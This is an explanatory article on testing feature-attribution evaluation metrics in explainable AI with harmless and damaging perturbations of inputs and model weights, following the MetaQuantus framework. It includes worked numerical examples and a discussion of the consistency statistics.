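# Testing explanation metrics with harmless and damaging perturbations

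## What explanation metrics measure and how they can fail

Researchers in explainable AI try to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people, and feature attribution is one of their most common tools. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number for its contribution to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the result as a vector that divides credit or blame among the features. For images, people usually draw this attribution map as a heatmap over the picture.

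Different attribution methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, so researchers have built metrics to score the maps. But a metric is a formula with settings, and it can fail too. Its score may jump when nothing important has changed, or stay the same after someone has scrambled the model. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, proposed MetaQuantus, a framework that tests metrics for both faults by changing the input or the model in a controlled way and recording what happens to the score.

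### From a model to a map to a score

A model assigns a four-pixel image, in which each pixel has brightness 1, to one of two classes. Its score for class A is 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, and its score for class B is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. The fourth pixel affects neither score. The model chooses class A, which scores 9 to class B's 6. The attribution method Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the slope of the class score with respect to that pixel. For class A, this gives the map (5, 3, 1, 0), whose values add up to the full score of 9.

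A real network has no formula that anyone can read off like this, but the steps are the same. Hedström and colleagues write them as three functions:

- The model f turns an input x into a predicted class ŷ.
- The attribution method Φ takes x, f and ŷ and returns a map ê.
- The metric Ψ takes the attribution method together with x, f and ŷ, and returns a single number q̂, the quality score.

Both Φ and Ψ have their own settings, such as the colour used to represent a "missing" pixel. Each function also takes the previous one's output as input, so uncertainty about the map makes the score uncertain too.

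Researchers have proposed many candidates for Ψ. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. These papers contain more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers merged into 41 groups of similar procedures; 25 of the groups can score feature attributions. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and the field has no consensus on when to use each one.

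### Five families of metric

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) sorts most metrics into six categories, and Hedström and colleagues use the same kind of grouping. They tested two metrics from each of five categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity and randomisation. They left out the sixth, axiomatic metrics, which measure how far a method satisfies formal properties, because such properties become ambiguous when measured on data.

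We can run the ten metrics on the four-pixel example, with a hypothetical bad attribution method for comparison. This method computes Input×Gradient and then reverses the order of the values. For the same image it returns (0, 1, 3, 5), which gives the most credit to the one pixel that the model ignores.

Faithfulness metrics measure whether features with high attributions drive the model's output. Faithfulness Correlation picks random groups of pixels, replaces each group with a baseline value such as black, and records how far the model's score drops. It then correlates these drops with each group's summed attributions, and a high correlation is good. If each group is a single pixel, the drops are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so Input×Gradient scores a perfect 1 and the reversed method scores about −0.97.

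Pixel-Flipping replaces pixels one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and measures the area under the curve of the model's score. If the map is right the score collapses early, so a low area is good. Under Input×Gradient the score runs 9, 4, 1, 0, 0, for an area of 9.5. Under the reversed method it runs 9, 9, 8, 5, 0, for an area of 26.5. (On real images nobody flips one pixel at a time, because it takes too long; Hedström and colleagues flipped them in batches.)

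Robustness metrics measure how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate both add small random noise to the input several times, compute a new map each time, and keep the largest change. Max-Sensitivity divides the change in the map by the size of the input, while the Local Lipschitz Estimate divides it by the size of the noise. Lower scores are better for both. For example, if the only noisy copy has pixel one raised by 0.1, and that pixel's attribution goes from 5 to 5.5, the map changes by 0.5. The input vector has length 2, so Max-Sensitivity is 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the Local Lipschitz Estimate is 0.5/0.1 = 5.

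Localisation metrics also need a mask that marks where the object is in the image. The Pointing-Game returns 1 if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise. Relevance Mass Accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. Higher scores are better for both. If the object covers pixels one and two, Input×Gradient puts 8/9 of its attribution on the object and the reversed method puts 1/9 there.

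Complexity metrics are computed from the attribution map alone. They are based on the idea that people find a short explanation easier to follow than one that spreads credit over everything. Sparseness is the Gini index of the attributions, which economists use to measure income inequality. A high value is good because it means that a few features hold most of the credit. The metric called Complexity is the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution. Lower entropy is better, and a perfectly even map over four pixels has the worst possible value, ln 4 or about 1.39.

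Randomisation metrics measure whether the map changes when it should. The Model Parameter Randomisation test replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, computes new maps, and averages their correlation with the original. Random Logit leaves the model unchanged and correlates the map for the predicted class with the map for another class. A low correlation is better on both, since a map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can hardly depend on what the network learned. An edge detector, which draws outlines from the image without using the model, would fail the parameter test. In the example, if the random weights for class A are (2, 0, 4, 1), the rank correlation between the new map and the original is 0. For Random Logit, the correlation between the maps for classes A and B is 0.2.

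| Metric | Family | Better score | Input×Gradient | Reversed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | Faithfulness | High | 1.00 | −0.97 |
| Pixel-Flipping | Faithfulness | Low | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| Max-Sensitivity | Robustness | Low | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Robustness | Low | 5 | 5 |
| Pointing-Game | Localisation | High | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Localisation | High | 0.89 | 0.11 |
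| Sparseness | Complexity | High | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Complexity (entropy) | Complexity | Low | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation | Randomisation | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Random Logit | Randomisation | Low | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Six of the ten metrics give the right method and the reversed one identical scores, because they measure properties that reversing a map doesn't change, namely how concentrated it is, how far it moves under noise, and how much it depends on the weights. This isn't a defect in the six metrics, but it means that a good score for sparseness or robustness is no evidence that the credit went to the right pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues make a similar point with an explanation that names the same concept for every input, which is perfectly stable and short but almost certainly wrong. They treat faithfulness, which they call "fidelity", as the foundation for the rest. The goal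 of faithfulness is I×G-style exactness, as in the toy example.

### When metrics of one family disagree

Faithfulness metrics disagree with each other. Hedström and colleagues trained a small image network, a ResNet-9, on handwritten digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds, and explained its predictions with three attribution methods. Gradient returns the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel, Integrated Gradients accumulates slopes along a path from a reference image to the input, and GradCAM builds a coarse map from the network's internal layers. They then scored all three methods with two faithfulness metrics, Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping. Gradient ranked first under one metric and last under the other.

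Someone who ran only one of the two metrics would get a clear answer without knowing that it depended on the choice of metric. If they chose the worse metric, the people who rely on the explanations would end up with the less faithful method.

Later work suggests that this disagreement isn't limited to one experiment. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, compared how faithfulness metrics rank attribution methods. One metric correlated moderately with the others, at around 0.5 to 0.65, and two showed no correlation with any other. Complexity metrics agreed somewhat more, with correlations of around 0.54 to 0.66 with each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that different measurable definitions of faithfulness can strictly reverse the order of the same two explanations. So the metrics would probably still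 disagree somewhat even if none of them were noisy.

### Why there is usually no answer key

With an ordinary classifier, we can settle this kind of dispute by comparing the model's prediction with the test set's label, such as "seven" for an image of a seven. But no test set has labels for how much each pixel mattered to a particular network, because nobody knows those values. The four-pixel model is an exception only because its formula is simple enough to show how much each pixel matters.

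Many metrics compare explanations with human annotations or artificial data as a substitute for true labels. They form the largest group in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 references. Human annotations, such as masks drawn around objects, record what a person would look at, which may differ from what the model uses. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct map highlights the water, but comparing it with a mask around the boat gives it a low score. When a map looks odd, the attribution method may have failed, or it may have correctly exposed an odd model, and you can't tell which from the picture alone. Artificial data has a similar problem. Hedström and colleagues point out that even when the designers of a dataset know which features determine the label, the trained model may have learned to use others. True labels for explanations would require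 perfect knowledge of the model.

A more awkward problem is that there may be no single correct map. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, since every attribution method builds in assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent. If pixel two of the example is turned black, giving it a value of 0, class A still scores highest. Input×Gradient now gives that pixel 0, because it adds nothing to the current score. Gradient gives it 3, because brightening it would raise the score by three times as much. I don't see how a label could establish which map is correct, since each correctly measures something different.

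### What can be tested without one

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because nobody can open a head and read off the true level of anxiety. They separate validity, whether a test measures what it should measure, from reliability, whether it gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, carried the distinction over to attribution metrics. A true test of validity would need the correct maps. Reliability needs only repeated measurements, and they proposed several kinds:

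- whether different images lead a metric to the same ranking of attribution methods,
- whether different attribution methods find the same images hard,
- whether different metrics agree about the same method.

They leave out the most familiar check, giving the same test twice, because a deterministic method applied to a fixed model returns the same map every time.

Hedström and colleagues propose a close substitute for that missing check. They hold the attribution method and the metric fixed and change only the input or the model's weights. Anyone can verify the effect of the change by comparing the model's predictions before and after it. The change was mild if the prediction stayed the same and damaging if it flipped. Even without knowing the correct attribution map, we can say that a metric should treat these two cases differently.

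Passing such a test shows only that a metric is reliable. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also notes. If the entropy metric were presented as a measure of faithfulness, its scores would be repeatable, but it would still give the reversed map in the example the same score as the correct one.

### Overreaction and underreaction

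A harmless perturbation is a change to the input or the model's weights that doesn't change the predicted class. A metric overreacts if its scores, or its ranking of attribution methods, change under a harmless perturbation. A damaging perturbation is one that does change the predicted class, and a metric underreacts if its scores do not worsen under it. In the four-pixel example, raising pixel one by 0.1 is harmless because class A still scores higher than class B, 9.5 to 6.1. Blacking out pixels one and two is damaging because class B then scores higher, 3 to 1.

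Hedström and colleagues call the corresponding desirable properties noise resilience (not overreacting) and adversary reactivity (not underreacting). The "attack" in adversary reactivity is just heavy random noise, with no adversary involved.

A metric can fail by changing its score after a harmless perturbation or by keeping the same score after a damaging one, and it is easy to avoid one fault by committing the other. A metric that returns 0.7 for every map, model and image never overreacts, but it is useless because it never responds to damage either. A metric that draws a new random number each time always changes when the model is damaged, but it changes just as much when nothing has happened, and it moves in the right direction only by chance. Hedström and colleagues built a constant metric and a random one to check that their procedure catches both. Real metrics can come close to these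 extremes. For example, the Pointing-Game becomes a constant metric when its mask covers the whole image, because it then returns 1 for any map.

### An unstable explanation or an unstable metric

Both attribution maps and the metrics that evaluate them can be unstable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, a 2026 paper, measures the instability of the map. Its ERI-S score converts the average drift of the attributions under small noise to a scale on which 1 means no drift and values near 0 mean the explanation is sensitive to noise. Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate measure much the same thing. A bad score on any of these is a finding about the attribution method, and the metric itself may be working perfectly.

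The fault can also lie in the network itself. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that a wrong map from a poor attribution method differs from an accurate map of a poorly trained network, and proposes a metric meant to separate the two. When a score jumps, the cause could therefore be the network, the attribution method or the metric.

The four-pixel example illustrates each of the last two. Raising pixel one by 0.1 changes Relevance Mass Accuracy for Input×Gradient from 0.889 to 0.895. The metric is working correctly here, because the map itself changed and the score reflects that. Faithfulness Correlation, however, can change even when the image, the model and the map stay the same. Suppose it is computed for the reversed method from just two random pairs of pixels. If the pairs are one and two, then three and four, the score is −1. If they are one and four, then two and three, the score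 is 1. Using many more groups, as one would in practice, shrinks this effect, but the variation still comes only from the metric's random draw.

Underreaction has the same ambiguity, and it is harder to spot. Blacking out pixels one and two flips the prediction to class B. If we keep explaining class A, Input×Gradient returns (0, 0, 1, 0), which is still an exact account of the class A score, and Faithfulness Correlation on single pixels is still 1. The metric has underreacted by the definition above, but its score is right because the explanation didn't get any worse.

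## Setting the harmless and the damaging perturbation

A test for whether a metric overreacts or underreacts changes the input or the model, and its result means little if the change is the wrong size. A sound metric will seem to overreact if the noise meant to be harmless is too strong, and to underreact if the noise meant to be damaging is too weak. Hedström and colleagues leave the tester to choose the amount of noise and check it against the model's predictions.

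### The definitions

Let ŷ be the model's prediction before the perturbation and y′ its prediction afterwards. The perturbation is harmless if

‖ŷ − y′‖ ≤ ε

and damaging if ‖ŷ − y′‖ > ε, where ε is a number much smaller than 1. The bars stand for a distance. For classification, Hedström and colleagues use the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences.

In classification, the tester doesn't need to choose a threshold ε and can simply check whether the predicted class changed. If a network classifies a digit as 3 both before and after the noise, the distance is 0, and if the prediction switches from 3 to 8, the distance is 5. Any ε between 0 and 1 sorts these two cases the same way.

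The decision boundary is the surface on which two classes tie for the highest score. Damaging noise on the input pushes the input across this boundary, while damaging noise on the weights moves the boundary past the input.

The test compares the model's prediction after the perturbation with its own earlier prediction. Comparing it with the dataset's correct label instead is an easy mistake to make in code. If a network classifies a 4 as a 9 both before and after noise is added, the noise was harmless. Misclassified inputs can therefore stay in the test.

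### A worked example

A model takes three features, a, b and c, and computes the score 2a + b − c. It predicts class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. For the input (1.0, 0.5, 0.2), Input×Gradient returns the map (2.0, 0.5, −0.2). The metric is entropy, for which lower is better.

| Case | Input (a, b, c) | Score | Class | Map for class A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) | 2.3 | A | (2.0, 0.5, −0.2) | 0.727 |
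| Harmless | (1.01, 0.49, 0.21) | 2.3 | A | (2.02, 0.49, −0.21) | 0.727 |
| Damaged | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | −0.4 | B | (0.2, 0.3, −0.9) | 0.892 |

Dividing each absolute value in the original map by the total of 2.7 gives shares of 0.741, 0.185 and 0.074, and an entropy of 0.727. The harmless noise barely changes these shares. The damage changes them to 0.143, 0.214 and 0.643, a more even spread that raises the entropy to 0.892. The metric passes both tests because its score barely changed under the harmless perturbation and got worse under the damaging one.

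The last map still explains class A, although the model now predicts B. Hedström and colleagues keep the explained class fixed because otherwise the scores before and after the perturbation would be for explanations of different classes.

One damaged input isn't much evidence, though. The input (0, 0.1, 1.0) scores −0.9, so it also flips the prediction to B. Its map is (0, 0.1, −1.0), with nearly all the credit on one feature, so the entropy falls to 0.305 and by this metric the map is better than the original. A test on this input alone would suggest that entropy underreacts, even though a test on the input in the table would suggest that it doesn't.

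### Running the two tests

Hedström and colleagues turn the definitions into an Input Perturbation Test and a Model Perturbation Test, which share one procedure:

1. Choose whether to perturb the input or the weights, and hold the other fixed.
2. Choose a type of noise that makes sense for the data, and a level meant to be harmless or damaging.
3. Add the noise, run the model again, and compare the new predicted class with the old one.
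4. Compute a new attribution map for the originally predicted class, and score it with the metric.
5. Repeat K times with fresh noise, for every test input and every attribution method.

The tester ends up with a set of scores from before the noise and K sets from after it, ready for a statistical comparison.

For images, the Input Perturbation Test adds a separate random number to each pixel, drawn uniformly from a range. The paper's example ranges are −0.001 to 0.001 for harmless noise and 0 to 1 for damaging noise. The damaging noise is never negative, so it brightens the image as well as scrambling it.

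The Model Perturbation Test multiplies every weight in the network by a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1. The example spread is 0.001 for harmless noise and 2.0 for damaging noise. Multiplying makes the noise proportional to the size of each weight, so a weight of zero doesn't change. If the spread is a standard deviation, as it is in the software, nearly every weight stays within 0.3% of its trained value at 0.001, and about 31% of the weights change sign at 2.0.

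In the example, multipliers of −0.5, 2 and 3 would turn the weights (2, 1, −1) into (−1, 2, −3). The original input would then score −0.6 and be assigned to class B. Its map would be (−1, 1, −0.6), with an entropy of 1.07, close to the worst possible value for three features.

These values are examples and not constants. In a tutorial for a spring school, the framework's first author, Hedström (2024), set up the same tests for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used different values for damage:

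| Noise | Example in the 2023 paper | ImageNet tutorial, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, harmless | −0.001 to 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Input, damaging | 0 to 1 | 3.0 |
| Weights, harmless | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weights, damaging | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The input noise is probably larger because the inputs are on a larger scale. ImageNet networks usually receive pixels that have been rescaled by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.23, so brightness runs from roughly −2.1 to 2.6 instead of 0 to 1. Noise of 1.0 then covers less than a quarter of the range, and noise of 3.0 covers about two thirds. Reusing a noise level from a paper therefore requires knowing the scale of the inputs it was used on.

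The smaller weight noise is harder to explain. At a spread of 0.5, only about 2% of the weights change sign. But errors in an early layer feed into every later one, so less noise per weight may be enough to ruin a deep network's predictions.

### Clipping

Very strong noise can produce impossible inputs, such as a pixel brighter than white. To stay close to the statistics of the data, Hedström and colleagues clip the bounds of the noise to the smallest and largest values in the test set. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise range of 0 to 3 becomes 0 to 1.

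This limits the noise but not the resulting image. A pixel at 0.9 that receives noise of 0.8 still ends up at 1.7. A tester who needs valid images should also clip the sum, which would bring that pixel back to 1. Clipping weakens the noise unevenly, since a pixel that is already white can't get any brighter, so it's best to check the predictions after clipping.

### Why only the input and the model

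Perturbing the attribution map itself, or the metric's settings, might seem more direct, and researchers have done both. Some have checked whether a metric scores a random map differently from a real one, and others have changed the colour that a faithfulness metric uses for missing pixels.

Nobody can verify how large a change made directly to an explanation map is. Suppose we change the map in the example from (2.0, 0.5, −0.2) to (1.9, 0.6, −0.2). A real network has no correct map to compare it with, and the model's prediction doesn't help because the map is not an input to the model. Whether the change was harmless is therefore a matter of opinion, and so is any verdict on the metric that reacted to it. If we add noise to the input or the weights instead, we can always check the model's prediction.

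The definitions also cover perturbing the input and the model at once, but Hedström and colleagues left that for later work, along with adding noise to the network's internal layers.

### How many repetitions

Repetition averages out lucky and unlucky draws like the two damaged inputs above. In their main experiments, Hedström and colleagues used K = 5 and ran the procedure three times to see how much the results varied between runs. They tested 1,024 images for each of two simple datasets, 384 for the digits on photographic backgrounds, and 206 for ImageNet. The 2024 tutorial uses K = 10 and five runs. According to the *MetaQuantus* software's page on PyPI, results can still shift slightly with the random seed, but the overall trends should hold.

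These numbers are small because the tests take a lot of computation. For ImageNet, 206 images with five draws, two noise levels, two tests and three runs come to 12,360 new maps for each attribution method. A metric like Max-Sensitivity needs ten more maps for each score, which takes the total past 120,000.

Any extra repetitions should probably go to the Model Perturbation Test. Input noise is different for every image, so five draws on 206 images give 1,030 separate disturbances. For weight noise, the approach that takes the least compute is to make one noisy copy of the network per draw and run all the images through it. K = 5 then gives only five damaged networks, and one odd copy can distort a fifth of the result.

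### The same noise affects inputs differently

The definitions apply to each input separately, but in practice a tester sets one noise level for the whole dataset. Slight noise changes the model's prediction for an input close to the decision boundary, while the prediction for an input far from it may stay the same under almost any noise.

A copied setting can be far off, as the three-feature example shows. The paper's example of damaging noise adds between 0 and 1 to each feature. For the input (1.0, 0.5, 0.2), this can lower the score by at most 1, from 2.3 to 1.3, so the class never changes and the noise is always harmless. Widening the range to between −1 and 1 flips the class in only about 5% of draws, but the same noise flips the class of (0.3, 0.2, 0.7), whose score is 0.1, in nearly half. Weight noise flips the class of the original input in about 29% of draws with a spread of 2.0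 and about 1% with a spread of 0.5.

The number of classes matters too. A network scrambled so badly that it predicts classes at random will still predict the original class some of the time. This rarely happens with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but with two classes it happens half the time, and adding more noise won't reduce it.

Counting inputs as damaged when their predicted class did not change makes a good metric look worse than it is. Suppose damaging noise changes the predicted class of only 600 images out of 1,000. The perturbation was by definition harmless for the other 400, so a good metric's score should stay the same on them. If the tester counts all 1,000 as damaged, the metric is penalized for 400 correct responses. A good metric is also penalized when supposedly harmless noise changes the class of some images, because its score should change on those.

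Anyone running these tests should report the share of predictions that changed at each noise level, separately for the input test and the model test. Without that share, a reader can't tell whether the metric failed to detect damage or the test caused none. Measuring it requires one extra pass through the model per image, a trivial amount of computation compared with producing the maps.

It is less clear how to handle the inputs that ended up in the wrong group. Dropping them leaves only cases that fit their definitions, but it also changes the sample. With noise between −1 and 1, the example input near the boundary would be kept about nine times as often as the one far from it, so the damage test would mostly cover inputs that the model was already unsure about.

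The alternative is to set the noise for each input. Tools that measure how easily noise fools a classifier have code for this, such as Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.additive_noise*. It tries increasing noise levels on one image, clips each noisy image to the valid range, and checks whether the prediction has changed. It can stop at the first level that changes the prediction. For testing a metric, going a few levels further gives clearer damage, because at the first level the image has only just crossed the decision boundary.

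### What a label can hide

Even when every input is in the right group, the label is a coarse measure of a perturbation's effect. Changing the example input from (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.9) lowers the score from 2.3 to 0.2. The score is still positive, so the class remains A and the perturbation counts as harmless. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence in A falls from 91% to 55%. The map is now (0.8, 0.3, −0.9) and its entropy is 1.01, which is worse than the 0.892 of the damaged input in the table. By the definition, the metric's response is an overreaction, even though the perturbation removed nearly all the evidence for class A.

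The opposite case, a damaging perturbation that barely changes the map, is just as easy to build. The input (0.3, 0.2, 0.79) scores 0.01 and belongs to class A. Raising c by 0.02 lowers the score to −0.01 and flips the class, so this counts as damage. But the map only changes from (0.6, 0.2, −0.79) to (0.6, 0.2, −0.81), and its entropy falls from 0.976 to 0.973. The metric appears insensitive to the damage because its score did not get worse, when in fact the map it measures had hardly changed.

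Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately exploit this by searching for the strongest perturbation that keeps the label or the weakest one that flips it. They see no practical point in such an attack, since the framework exists to help the person running it. That seems right about deliberate attacks, but random noise can produce the same cases by accident, especially when many inputs lie near the boundary.

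A simple safeguard is to record the change in the model's score or probability alongside the label. The general definition allows this if ŷ is the list of class probabilities instead of a single label. Then ε matters again, and a tester might require that harmless noise move the probabilities by no more than 0.05 in total. The harmless input in the table passes because its score didn't change. The input that fell from 91% to 55% fails, with a total change of 0.72. For damage, a tester could require that the old class lose by a clear margin. Unlike the label rule, both requirements need a threshold that somebody has to choose and defend.

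### Noise that suits the data

Uniform pixel noise is a convenient choice for photographs, but Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) warn that noise which doesn't occur in real images can take a model outside the range of its training data, where its predictions and their explanations become unreliable. Their paper, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examines aerial and satellite images.

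In one of their illustrations, a model identified farmland in an aerial photograph with a confidence of 0.90. Covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle removed some of the evidence, yet the confidence rose to 0.99. This change is harmless by the label rule, but it is hard to say how a metric should respond to it.

Klotz and colleagues recommend matching the type of noise to the type of image. Radar images naturally contain speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the signal, so bright areas vary more than dark ones. If speckle shifts values by 20%, a pixel at 10 moves by 2 and a pixel at 100 moves by 20. Multispectral images, which record several bands of light, including some that people can't see, mostly contain noise that adds to the signal and doesn't depend on its strength. The recommendation is for robustness metrics, which add their own noise, but it applies equally to the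 noise used to test a metric.

In their own tests of ten metrics, Klotz and colleagues replaced the uniform input noise with Gaussian noise to keep the images physically plausible. They ran the tests on 512 images with K = 5. Their three datasets contain only optical images, so the advice about speckle is still based on how radar works, not on a test of metrics.

After matching the type of noise, one still has to set the amount. Klotz and colleagues note that many models are naturally resistant to certain kinds of noise, and a model trained on speckled images may well be unaffected by a level of speckle that would ruin another model's predictions. The share of changed predictions therefore needs checking for every combination of model, dataset and noise.

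Adding small random numbers often makes no sense for data other than images. A customer table might have a column for the number of children, where 2.4 is not a possible value. A tester can't add uniform noise to words either, and would have to swap in synonyms or perturb the numbers the model uses to represent each word. Hedström and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and named tables, text and time series as future work.

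### Several labels at once

Many models assign more than one label to an input, such as forest, river and farmland for a satellite image. Hedström and colleagues extend their definitions to these multi-label models by writing each prediction as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each label the model assigns. The L1 distance between two lists is the number of labels that changed. With ε below 1, a perturbation is harmless only if every label stays the same, and damaging if any label changes.

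Klotz and colleagues had to modify the software to apply the tests to models of this kind. They computed a separate attribution map for each label. In the dataset with the most labels per image, images have an average of about three of the 19 possible labels.

Separate maps create a difficulty that the extended definition doesn't resolve. Suppose noise makes the model miss the river but doesn't affect its prediction of the forest. The list of labels has changed, so the perturbation counts as damaging, and the metric's score for the forest map should get worse even though the forest prediction is the same. It would be more sensible to classify the perturbation separately for each label, as damaging for the river map and harmless for the forest map. This also gives the tester more usable cases from each noisy image.

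### Predictions without classes

The definitions are harder to apply to regression models, which predict a quantity such as the price of a house. Almost any noise changes the predicted price by some amount, so there is no natural line between a prediction that stayed the same and one that changed. The threshold ε, which could be ignored in classification, now determines whether a perturbation counts as harmless or damaging.

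Whether a change counts as harmless also depends on the units. If noise moves a predicted price from £200,000 to £203,000, the distance is 3,000 when the model works in pounds and 0.003 when it works in millions. Requiring ε to be much smaller than 1 makes the same change damaging in the first case and harmless in the second. Hedström and colleagues say that regression would need a properly derived threshold and leave that problem open.

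Until there is a solution, a tester could tie the threshold to something meaningful in the task, such as the model's typical error on test data. If the model's prices are usually off by £15,000, a shift of £3,000 is small by comparison. It would also help to use two thresholds, for example by calling shifts below £3,000 harmless and shifts above £60,000 damaging, and ignoring everything in between. These numbers are judgement calls, so the tester should repeat the analysis with different ones and check whether the conclusion about the metric changes.

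## Measuring whether scores and rankings moved as they should

Hedström and colleagues use two kinds of number to summarise the scores from before the noise and from the K noisy runs. Intra-consistency (IAC) compares one attribution method's scores before and after the noise. Inter-consistency (IEC) measures whether the metric still ranks several attribution methods in the same order under harmless noise.

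The tester calculates each number twice, once for harmless noise and once for damage. This gives four values between 0 and 1, and higher is better for all of them. Values for noise and damage can't be compared directly, because 0.5 can be a good result under harmless noise and a failure under damage.

### Comparing scores with a signed-rank test

IAC is an average of p-values:

IAC = (1/K) Σₖ d(q̂, q′ₖ)

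Here q̂ is the list of scores for the N test images before the noise, and q′ₖ is the list for the same images in run k. The function d returns the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for whether paired measurements have shifted. A low p-value means that the scores moved in a way that would rarely happen by chance, while a high one means that the test did not detect a systematic shift.

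Hedström and colleagues chose this test because the size of a metric's score often means little by itself. An entropy of 8 and a correlation of 0.3 are on unrelated scales, but the test uses only the signs and the order of the changes, so it works the same way for both. For a single run, it has four steps:

1. Subtract each image's old score from its new one.
2. Rank the changes by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest.
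3. Add up the ranks of the increases, and separately the ranks of the decreases.
4. Find how often the smaller sum would come out this small, or smaller, if every change were equally likely to go up or down.

Suppose a metric scores one attribution method on six images before and after harmless noise:

| Image | Before | After | Change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | +0.01 | 1 |
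| 2 | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.50 | +0.03 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | −0.04 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | +0.05 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.55 | +0.06 | 6 |

The ranks of the increases add up to 15 and those of the decreases to 6. Six changes can have 2⁶ = 64 patterns of plus and minus signs, and in 28 of these the smaller rank sum is 6 or less. The p-value is therefore 28/64, or 0.44.

If two more runs with fresh noise give p-values of 0.84 and 0.16, IAC is (0.44 + 0.84 + 0.16)/3 = 0.48. This average is not a p-value, so the usual cut-off of 0.05 doesn't apply. For example, four p-values of 0.01 and one of 0.96 average 0.20, although four of the five runs show a clear shift.

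### Direction counts and size does not

Suppose instead that harmless noise raises the score of all six images by 0.001. The decreases now have a rank sum of 0. Only two of the 64 possible sign patterns are this extreme (all increases or all decreases), so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/64 = 0.031. With ten images it would be 2/1,024 = 0.002. By this measure the metric responds far too strongly to harmless noise, even though a change of 0.001 is negligible.

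If every change in the first example were five times larger, the scores would move by 0.05 to 0.30. The signs and ranks would stay the same, so the p-value would still be 0.44. A metric whose scores jump widely in both directions can therefore pass the test, even though a tiny shift in one direction fails it. This is because the test uses ranks, which also let it compare metrics with different scales.

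The entropy metric seems to be a published example of the tiny shift. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, its IAC under harmless input noise was 0.009, yet its ranking of six attribution methods stayed the same on almost every image. Slight noise probably spreads a little credit over pixels that had almost none, which would slightly raise the entropy of nearly every image's explanation.

The standard version of the test discards unchanged scores, so if 1,018 of 1,024 images keep exactly the same score and the other six all fall, the p-value is again 0.031. This matters for metrics such as the Pointing-Game, whose scores of 0 or 1 rarely change. If no score changes, the test has nothing to rank, and the code needs a rule for that case. Hedström and colleagues report an IAC of 1 for their constant metric under harmless noise, which is the sensible choice.

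### More images make the same shift look worse

A statistical test should detect smaller effects as the sample grows. This helps establish whether an effect exists, but it makes IAC depend on how many images the tester used.

For example, let each image's score change at random, with an average upward shift equal to a tenth of the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the expected IAC is roughly:

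| Images | IAC under harmless noise | IAC under damage, after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 206 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The metric and the shift are the same in every row, yet under harmless noise the metric looks fairly stable with 50 images and very unstable with 1,024. Damaging perturbations produce the opposite error, where a weak response looks almost perfect if there are enough images. Raising K doesn't help, because more runs make the average p-value more precise without changing the value it converges to.

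This makes it risky to compare IAC between datasets. The sample sizes may also differ by more than the reported 1,024 images for MNIST and 206 for ImageNet. Hedström and colleagues processed the ImageNet images in batches of 50, and the ImageNet command on the software's PyPI page covers a single batch. In the tutorial by Hedström (2024), the analysis code loads a separate set of the four values for each batch and then averages them. Each ImageNet p-value therefore probably comes from about 50 images, a twentieth of the number for MNIST.

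A tester comparing two datasets should draw the same number of images from each and report the total number of images and the number used to compute each p-value.

### Why a noisy metric averages 0.5

Some metrics, such as Faithfulness Correlation, give slightly different scores each time they run on the same image and model. When harmless noise causes no real shift in such a metric's scores, its IAC averages about 0.5 rather than close to 1.

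When there is no real shift, p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so their average is about 0.5. The same happens with a deterministic metric if the harmless noise raises its scores on some images and lowers them on others, with no overall trend.

An IAC of 0.5 under harmless noise is the best that can be expected from a metric whose scores scatter randomly. Values near 1 occur mainly when the scores hardly move, or when the increases and decreases happen to cancel in nearly every run. An IAC of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean "half stable", and there is no reason to prefer a metric with 0.6 to one with 0.5.

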